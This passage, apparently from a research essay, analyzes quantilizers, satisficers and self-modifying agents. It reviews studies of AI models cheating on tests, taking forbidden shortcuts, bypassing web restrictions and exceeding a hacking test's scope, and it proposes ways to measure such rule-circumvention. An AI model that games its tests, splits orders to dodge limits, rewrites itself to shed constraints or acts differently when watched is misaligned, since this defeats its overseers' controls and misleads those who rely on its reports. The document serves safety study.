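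Kosoy's rule differs from ordinary quantilizing when one choice affects all the later ones. Human buyers spend 1/10,000 of their time on the supplier portal that skips the manager's review. An agent that quantilizes each action could occasionally move the company's account there and then stay indefinitely, because everything it did there would look ordinary. Under Kosoy's rule, an agent that spent all its time on the portal would have a ratio of 10,000 and a penalty of 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 per order, far more than it could earn. Laidlaw and his colleagues proposed a similar occupancy penalty, but it averages the ratios, whereas Kosoy's penalty depends on the largest one.

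Kosoy found that the resulting "quantilal" policy doesn't need to depend on how the agent reached its current situation. If later rewards count for less by a constant factor per step, the policy doesn't depend on the time either. Ordinary optimal policies share both properties, but they don't need to randomize, while the quantilal policy generally does.

The quantilal policy is also feasible to compute. Kosoy first showed that a computer can approximate it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) then proved that the exact policy can be computed in polynomial time too. Quantilizing over many steps is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing.

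These results require a finite list of situations and known probabilities, and an agent in the real world would have to learn both. The method also assumes that harm is additive, since each penalty applies to a single situation. It can limit split orders if the description of a situation records what the agent has already ordered for the same requirement. To catch the pattern in Taylor's trading example, the description would have to include the whole history of trades, which is infeasible over a million minutes.

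### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Everything so far assumes that the agent keeps its decision rule, but an agent that can rewrite its own software might replace that rule. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that turning itself into a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold.

A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Armstrong argued that having a maximizer around therefore yields at least as much expected utility as having a satisficer, unless someone punishes agents for being maximizers. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated strategy that meets its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself, or become a maximizer and leave the work to its new self. If self-modification is simple, becoming a maximizer is easier. Armstrong concluded that we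 should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found an exceedingly good way to forbid them from becoming maximizers.

Armstrong's title overstates his argument. A satisficing purchasing agent with a threshold of 0.893 can wait for the manager and score 0.900, or become a maximizer and score 0.903. Both scores meet the threshold, so the agent may become a maximizer but has no particular reason to prefer that option. One commenter asked why an agent whose expected utility was already high enough wouldn't be content to stay as it was. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would satisfy the requirement, while staying a satisficer might not.

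Another commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which an agent does miss its threshold if it remains a satisficer. Sally, who is content with an expected nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses them, she gets ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximizer, so she does.

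Sally's problem arises because she chooses one move at a time. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would already behave as a maximizer in many situations. A commenter pointed out that it would still differ from a maximizer, because it could apply its original way of choosing whenever several strategies reached the threshold. That choice might determine whether the agent obeys the spending limit.

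Other replies questioned the definition of a satisficer. One commenter proposed a utility function that stops rising at nine paperclips, which would give the agent no reason to prefer a maximizer. If utility also fell when the expected number went above eleven, the agent would strictly prefer not to create another that makes as many as possible. Armstrong answered that these agents are maximizers with bounded utility functions, and the two largely agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words. The second proposal resembles Armstrong's later design with an upper bound. With that design, a purchasing agent with a target range of 0.895 to 0.902 couldn't simply turn into a maximizer that scores 0.903.

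Armstrong also considered an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. He thought it would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expected utility could never fall without new information.

In Arbital's *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors, or rewrite itself into agents, that think the same way in that respect. An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in that respect, because under ordinary circumstances it would build only agents with the same goal. Reflective consistency is weaker and requires only that the agent would approve of another agent like itself. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, because building another satisficer would meet its threshold, but it is not reflectively stable, because building a maximizer would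 meet the threshold too.

An agent that uses a second criterion to choose among good-enough plans has a reason to keep its restriction. For example, if it chooses the acceptable successor that would split the fewest orders, it will keep a version that waits and reject a maximizer that splits every order. This works only if the criterion counts the splits successors make and the agent can predict them.

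### How an ε-optimal agent can deteriorate

An agent with a small tolerance ε can't accept a successor that loses more than ε. Under discounting, it may still change greatly, because a loss in the distant future hardly counts when the agent makes its choice. Tětek and colleagues calculated how bad the agent's successors can become.

In their model, the agent chooses at every step both an action and the policy that it will use at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 per step, discounted by γ. If the agent is ε-optimal at the start, the average loss looking forward from step t can be as large as

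ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

For the proof, suppose the policy in use at step t loses L utility on average from that step onwards, compared with the original policy. Discounted to the first step, this loss is γᵗ⁻¹ × L. The agent is ε-optimal at the first step, so γᵗ⁻¹ × L can't exceed ε, which means L can't exceed ε/γᵗ⁻¹. L also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), because that is the maximum possible utility.

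With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit doubles about every 69 steps.

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step onwards, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 801 | 31 |
| 901 | 85 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

The limit reaches the maximum after about 917 steps. Heavier discounting makes this problem come sooner. If γ is 0.9, the maximum is 10, and the limit reaches it after about 67 steps.

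Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can perform this badly by constructing one. At each step, it can take a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0. Each policy names the next one as its successor, and they all take the good action until about step 917 and the bad one forever after. Discounted to the start, the later loss is only 0.01, which is within the agent's tolerance. For other steps, the construction comes within a factor of γ of the limit.

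The limit applies to the average over all possible histories, so a single unlucky history can be much worse. An agent could choose a successor that behaves perfectly unless it sees a rare signal, and then takes the bad action forever. With the same ε and γ, a signal that comes 1 time in 10,000 fits within the tolerance, even if it comes at the first step. The paper gives this example but swaps the rare and common signals.

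An agent that can't modify itself may have to pass the tolerance test in every situation it reaches, which keeps its loss within ε throughout. Self-modification removes this protection because the later policies don't have to pass the test. They can do anything, since they can lose all the available utility. The theorem doesn't imply that they will circumvent a restriction, but the original agent's compliance with the spending limit doesn't guarantee that its successors will comply after step 917.

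Perfect optimizers with slightly wrong beliefs do not deteriorate in this way. Such an agent judges every successor by its current beliefs and accepts only one that looks at least as good as what it has. Its successors therefore remain optimal according to the same beliefs, and the error stays the same size. The theorem gives the same result because ε/γᵗ⁻¹ is zero at every step when ε is zero, so self-modification causes no loss on average. The losses from inaccurate beliefs described earlier therefore apply with or without self-modification. The same is true of an inaccurate utility function, or of a discount factor that makes the agent too impatient. If an agent has all these faults and also falls short of maximizing, only the loss from falling short grows over time.

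A perfect optimizer whose utility omits the hidden cost of 10 won't deteriorate, but it will get around the spending limit by splitting every large order from the first day.

The result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say not every such agent would do so badly. They assume the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, that its utility doesn't count self-modification as good or bad, and that no human can correct it. An agent whose errors were random might drift much more slowly, and one that knew about its own errors might be reluctant to modify itself. If the company could restore the original software every 100 steps, and the software was ε-optimal each time, the limit would never exceed 0.03.

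The outcome is acceptable by the agent's own standards, because it has lost at most 0.01 as measured at the start. But the deterioration matters if the designers care about the distant future as much as the present. They may have included discounting only because planning further ahead takes too much computation, and they would then mind a collapse after step 917 a great deal.

### Whether a quantilizer keeps its rule

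The key idea in Yudkowsky's account on Arbital is that a quantilizer is less inclined to rewrite itself as a maximizer, or to build a more powerful optimizer, than to carry on as it is. But in *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) doubt that quantilizing will "tile", meaning that each agent passes its rule on to the next, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

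These views are easier to reconcile once we ask whether the quantilizer chooses among outcomes or actions. Yudkowsky describes one that chooses among outcomes. He compares it to an agent facing an adversary that can make an outcome very bad if it would have been unlikely under the status quo. Such an agent avoids steering the future towards any single outcome, as building a maximizer would. If the quantilizer instead chooses among actions, as in the purchasing example, rewriting itself as a maximizer is one of them. The ranking favours this action because a maximizer scores higher, and only the action's low base probability keeps it rare.

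That probability could be zero, because people can't rewrite themselves from quantilizers into maximizers and so records of human decisions contain no example of it. But human buyers sometimes change the software they work with. Suppose they turn a purchasing program into a maximizer in one decision out of a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then do this in up to 1 decision out of 10,000. At that rate, its chance of doing so at least once over 10,000 decisions is 63%, compared with 1% for the human buyers. A split order is over once the goods arrive, but a single decision to become a maximizer would end the protection permanently, because the agent would go on splitting orders.

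If the agent could only submit completed order forms, this route would be ruled out, since a form can't rewrite the software. An agent with wider duties, such as maintaining its own code, would need a separate safeguard.

There are few general results about which agents can trust their successors. An agent would like to know that a more capable successor will pursue its goals, even though it can't predict what the successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways this can fail. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning run into logical inconsistency. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason may put off a task forever, since they can always do it later. A purchasing agent of that kind might leave every request for approval to its next version. The existing results cover only limited decision rules, such as satisficers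 with a threshold. They can show that a satisficer may safely approve another satisficer, but this doesn't stop it from approving a maximizer.

### Calling a stronger optimizer

An agent can get the benefit of a maximizer without changing itself, by building or calling one. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered this the real danger of satisficers. Creating a helper that gathers as many resources as it can is often a simple and effective way to reach a threshold, and the helper may continue unsupervised after the satisficer has reached the threshold.

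Building a hard optimizer to do the job would take an agent very little effort, so a limit on effort won't prevent it. Arbital observes that even a sufficiently intelligent human, asked not to work unreasonably hard, might get lazy and build an AI to do the job. Yudkowsky doesn't want building a hard optimizer to count as mild, however easy it is, and he would apply the same rule to optimizers that an agent creates as a side effect of its plans.

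It is difficult to say where delegation begins. Even a thermostat is a kind of optimizer, since it pushes part of its surroundings towards a particular temperature. If a designer lets the agent build thermostats because they are harmless, the agent may be able to add a lot of optimization in small pieces without building anything that looks like a second agent, but if the designer forbids them, the agent can hardly do anything useful. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent could perhaps build others that are as mild as itself, but he leaves open how to measure mildness.

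Suppose human buyers ask an online service for a purchasing plan in 1 decision out of 20, and nearly always follow it. The service used to suggest ordinary orders, but after an upgrade it returns the plan with the highest score, which splits the order. A quantilizer that picks each action separately from the top 1% of the base distribution can ask the service every time, because asking makes up 5% of that distribution. It can then follow the advice every time, as people nearly always do. Neither action is unusual for a human buyer, but the agent ends up splitting every large order. The base distribution describes what people did with the old service, so it gives no protection against what the new one recommends.

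Delegating to a helper can defeat the cap even if the helper is itself a quantilizer. Suppose the agent and its helper both have q = 0.01, and the helper suggests splits up to 1% of the time. If the agent takes one suggestion per order, it splits up to 1% of its orders. But if it collects many suggestions and picks at random from the best 1% of them, the two caps multiply. The agent may then split orders up to 10,000 times as often as human buyers do, so the two together can act as a maximizer and again split every order.

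The designers can avoid this by having the agent draw complete order plans from a model of the human buyers. A stronger optimizer can then score the plans without weakening the cap, because the cap holds for any ranking. The optimizer could not add plans of its own, so the company would gain only better choices among human plans.

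## Testing whether a real system's shortfall protects a restriction

The guarantees above apply to agents whose designers chose their decision rule. Carey's experiments with quantilizers and the simulations comparing KL with chi-squared penalties tested such rules directly, but most of the evidence on trained systems comes from models that nobody designed to fall short of the maximum.

### Weak search and sudden shifts

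Even very crude optimizers find loopholes. Digital evolution copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that score best, without any foresight. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects researchers' anecdotes about it, including some in which evolution exposed hidden bugs in the researchers' code. The organizers gathered the stories through mailing lists, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often this happens.

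In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the question more systematically. They built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agent's capability by changing its size, its training time, how finely it could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed abruptly past some level of capability, and its true reward dropped sharply. An agent just below such a threshold would look safe in testing, like the purchasing agent that examines only ten plans and rarely comes across a split.

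### Tasks that models can pass only by cheating

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. The models had instructions to follow the specification, so they could pass only by disobeying. On SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected result was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result.

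GPT-5 was far from maximizing its test results. If a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, it averaged 0.54 on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, when cheating every time would have scored 1. Its shortfall of 0.46 is much larger than the tolerances of 0.001 and 0.01 in the running example, yet it cheated on more than half the tasks, because the gain from cheating was 1.

Small changes to the set-up could greatly reduce cheating. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under strict ones, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Under the strict instructions, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, the same instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving the models a way to stop and call for a human helped much more there, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%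 and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An agent that maximized its test results would have ignored this option, since stopping scores no better than failing.

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, found that the rate of cheating also varies greatly between tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a collection of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the scoring code for the research tasks, but those tasks may also have been harder.

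METR then tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each wording. Without them, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. It did so just as often when told not to cheat, and in 95% of runs when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. With 20 runs, an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the differences could easily be chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour. Human testers had a cash incentive to score well on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way, though humans had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

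Newer models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks.

### When the model could have complied

The purchasing agent can finish its job honestly by waiting for the manager, unlike a model facing an impossible test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step data and programming tasks that had both an honest solution and shortcuts. The models took a shortcut in 0% to 13.9% of runs. When Thaman made the honest work harder but left the same shortcuts available, the rate rose for every model. We would expect this if the gain matters, because a workaround's gain increases when the best compliant option gets worse. But the harder tasks also had tighter time limits and more distractions,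 which may have affected the models in other ways.

Tightening the environment, for instance by restricting which files the models could read, cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the share of completed tasks almost unchanged. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is opposition, because it makes the workaround harder to use without changing how the model chooses.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to varying the gain. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one task, a team has run short of cloud-computing credits, and the agent needs approval from finance to take another team's credits. The researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time and ran each version 210 times.

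| Situation | Runs in which a model took the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the prompt calls the task critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, but the rule is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 | 17.6% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |

When the official procedure worked, the models nearly always completed the task, so the shortcut could save them some effort but hardly improve the result. They took it in 1.9% of runs. When the procedure was blocked, finishing the task could depend on the shortcut, and they took it about nine times as often. They took a permitted shortcut far less often when it was useless. These comparisons suggest that models circumvent restrictions more often when they have more to gain, although describing the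 task as critical made no difference.

The evidence is limited. Nobody measured the gain in these situations, so we can't say how the rate changes as shortcuts go from useless to decisive. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases across all versions of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the effect of blocking the procedure depends on the particular tasks.

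A review confirmed 83 cases in which the model deliberately took a shortcut to finish the task. In 74 of them, the model had tried the official procedure first. The satisficer that starts with the company's standard procedure behaves the same way.

### Incidents outside the benchmarks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites and systems. Two of the report's four categories cover Claude working around a restriction, one on access to data and the other on its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found caused minimal harm, but some involved US government websites. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

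These cases confirm that the behaviour also occurs outside artificial benchmarks. They don't show how often it occurs, because a list of incidents leaves out the times when Claude met a restriction and stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a more serious incident. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, and in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range of 10% to 36%) the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. But the testers had given the model a hacking task, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence of how often it would get around a spending limit.

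### Why these rates don't reveal a tolerance

Falling well short of optimal has not prevented models from circumventing restrictions. Estimating each model's tolerance from its behaviour would assume that the model is trying to maximize a score and stopping slightly early, but nobody has shown that these models maximize any utility function. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests. It attributes the cheating to a habit that was rewarded in training and has carried over to similar tasks.

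Experiments with simple games give another reason for doubt. Multiplying all of an expected utility maximizer's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change its choices. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) rescaled payoffs this way and found that the models' cooperation rates shifted by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five models' rates often moved in opposite directions. In *Exploit or conform?* (2026), multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 mostly had little effect, but in one condition it raised a model's cooperation rate from 0.36 to 0.69.

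Some models may respond differently to a gain of 0.003 than to a gain of 3 on a scale a thousand times larger, so a tolerance measured in one set of units might not apply in another.

More basically, most of these tests offered a large gain, often the difference between passing and failing, so we can't infer from them how a model would act when the gain is small. A model that cheats to avoid failing might still wait for the manager when splitting the order would raise the chance of punctual delivery by only 0.3 percentage points, or it might split the order out of habit.

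### A test that varies the gain

A tester could keep the task fixed and change only the gain from circumventing the restriction. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) similarly varies what a model has to pay to make a query, leaves the rest of the task unchanged and records how often the model makes an unsafe choice.

For the purchasing agent, the tester would keep the $8,000 requirement, the $5,000 limit and the wording of the prompt the same. Waiting for approval would always score 0.900. The score for splitting the purchase would start at 0.900, a gain of zero, and rise in steps. The tester should also include a version in which splitting scores less than waiting. If the agent still splits the purchase, the tester should suspect that the agent has misjudged the options or misunderstood the limit, because the score gives it no reason to split.

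The prompt should state both scores. Otherwise, an agent that waits may have failed to notice the gain. Everything else that might affect compliance, such as the chance of an audit, has to stay the same, since Okamoto and colleagues found that wording about audits and fines could sharply reduce a model's compliance. Testers should also repeat the test with the scores in different units.

The designs described earlier would produce different patterns. The table is based on the assumption that human buyers split 1 order in 10,000 and wait for the manager on all the others.

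| Agent | Gain of 0 | Gain of 0.003 | Gain of 0.03 | Gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Depends on how it breaks ties | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tolerance of 0.01 | Any rate | Any rate | 100% | 100% |
| Typical error of 0.01 in each score | 50% | 58% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.013% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Up to 1%, depending on how it breaks ties | 1% | 1% | 1% |

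Results at a single gain can be misleading. At a gain of 0.003, the agent with a KL penalty looks much safer than the quantilizer, but at 0.1 it splits most of its orders. An agent with a tolerance might always comply at 0.003 and never at 0.03. A good result therefore supports the restriction only for the gains tested, so the largest of these should be at least as large as any gain the agent is likely to encounter in use.

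### Varying effort and strength

An agent that waits for the manager may have considered splitting the order and rejected the idea, or it may not have thought of it. To distinguish these cases, the tester can repeat the whole test with more room to reason and with stronger models. If splitting becomes more common, the restriction was relying at least partly on the agent's limited ability. The tester could also mention in the prompt that two smaller orders are possible. If the agent still waits, it isn't because it was unaware of the option.

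Testers can't predict from the results so far how extra reasoning effort will affect a model. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models behaved at least as badly with no reasoning as with a lot, so a little reasoning may have helped them reconsider.

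Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is also mixed. Rogero cites one study that found they cheat less and two that mostly found they cheat more, with exceptions for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other.

### Comparing a trained model with its base model

A tester can look for a cap like a quantilizer's in a trained model by running the same test on the original model, before that training, and dividing the trained model's circumvention rate by the original's.

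Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this for four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings about 1.3 to 2.7 times as often as the earlier one (an increase of 32% to 170%). The increase was much larger in coding tasks, which were common in the models' training, than in the other settings.

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and initial training. The model later trained mostly to imitate examples took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while the one trained by reinforcement learning took them in 13.9%, about 23 times as often. The first rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.6%, so the true multiple could be as low as about 4 or well over 100. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

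A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a cap of 100, so a multiple of 23 would satisfy it. But with a starting rate of 0.6%, that cap would allow the model to take shortcuts in 60% of runs. Staying within a fixed multiple protects a restriction only if the base model very rarely breaks it.

The base rate can also be low because the model isn't competent enough to reach the point where it could cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that some of their earlier models struggled to get that far in the more complicated settings. Training that made such a model more competent would raise its rate even if it were no more willing to cheat. The tester can reduce this problem by counting only the runs in which the model reaches the choice between complying and circumventing.

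A small multiple at one gain also doesn't prove that a cap exists. In the table of patterns above, the agent with a KL penalty splits 1.35 times as often as its base at a gain of 0.003, and almost 7,000 times as often at 0.1. Test results support the claim that a model behaves as if it had a cap only if the multiple stays within the limit at every gain and every level of effort the tester tries. Even then, the test covers only workarounds the tester can recognize.

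### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the agent never splits an order during the test. Its true rate might still be above zero. If it splits with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no splits in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance of seeing no splits is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a split. Seeing none supports a rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For large n, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

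| Trials with no breach | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single split in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The trials have to be independent, so 3,000 runs of the same prompt are a poor substitute for 3,000 different purchases. If the tester ran 30 prompts 100 times each, and the agent's behaviour depended almost entirely on the prompt, the test would be closer to 30 trials, for which the limit is about 10%. Behaviour can differ greatly between tasks, as in METR's results, where o3 cheated in fewer than 1 in 100 runs across one collection of tasks and in every run of a task from another. The tester should therefore vary the equipment, suppliers and wording, while keeping the gain the same within each group of trials.

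Each combination of gain, level of effort and model needs its own set of trials. Five gains, two levels of effort and two models make 20 combinations. At 3,000 runs per combination, that is 60,000 runs. Thaman's runs cost between $5 and $50 each with the leading models, so at that price the total would be between $300,000 and $3 million. A purchasing decision is shorter than Thaman's tasks and should be much cheaper to test, but the cost helps explain why studies of this kind usually include only tens or hundreds of runs per condition.

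Measuring the multiple takes even more data. If the base model splits 1 order in 10,000, the tester would need about 300,000 runs to see roughly 30 splits, enough to estimate its rate reasonably well. Finding no splits in a smaller sample wouldn't help, because that gives only an upper limit on the base rate, and showing that the trained model stays within 100 times the base rate requires a lower limit. When the model makes the choice in a single short answer, a tester with access to its internal probabilities can read the rate directly from them.

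The limit applies only to the conditions of the test, however many trials the tester runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts in Thaman's standard tasks, which put the upper limit on their rates at 1.3%. On the harder versions, Sonnet took shortcuts in 1.8% of runs and Opus in 1.2%. A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they could not detect suspicion that a model didn't express.
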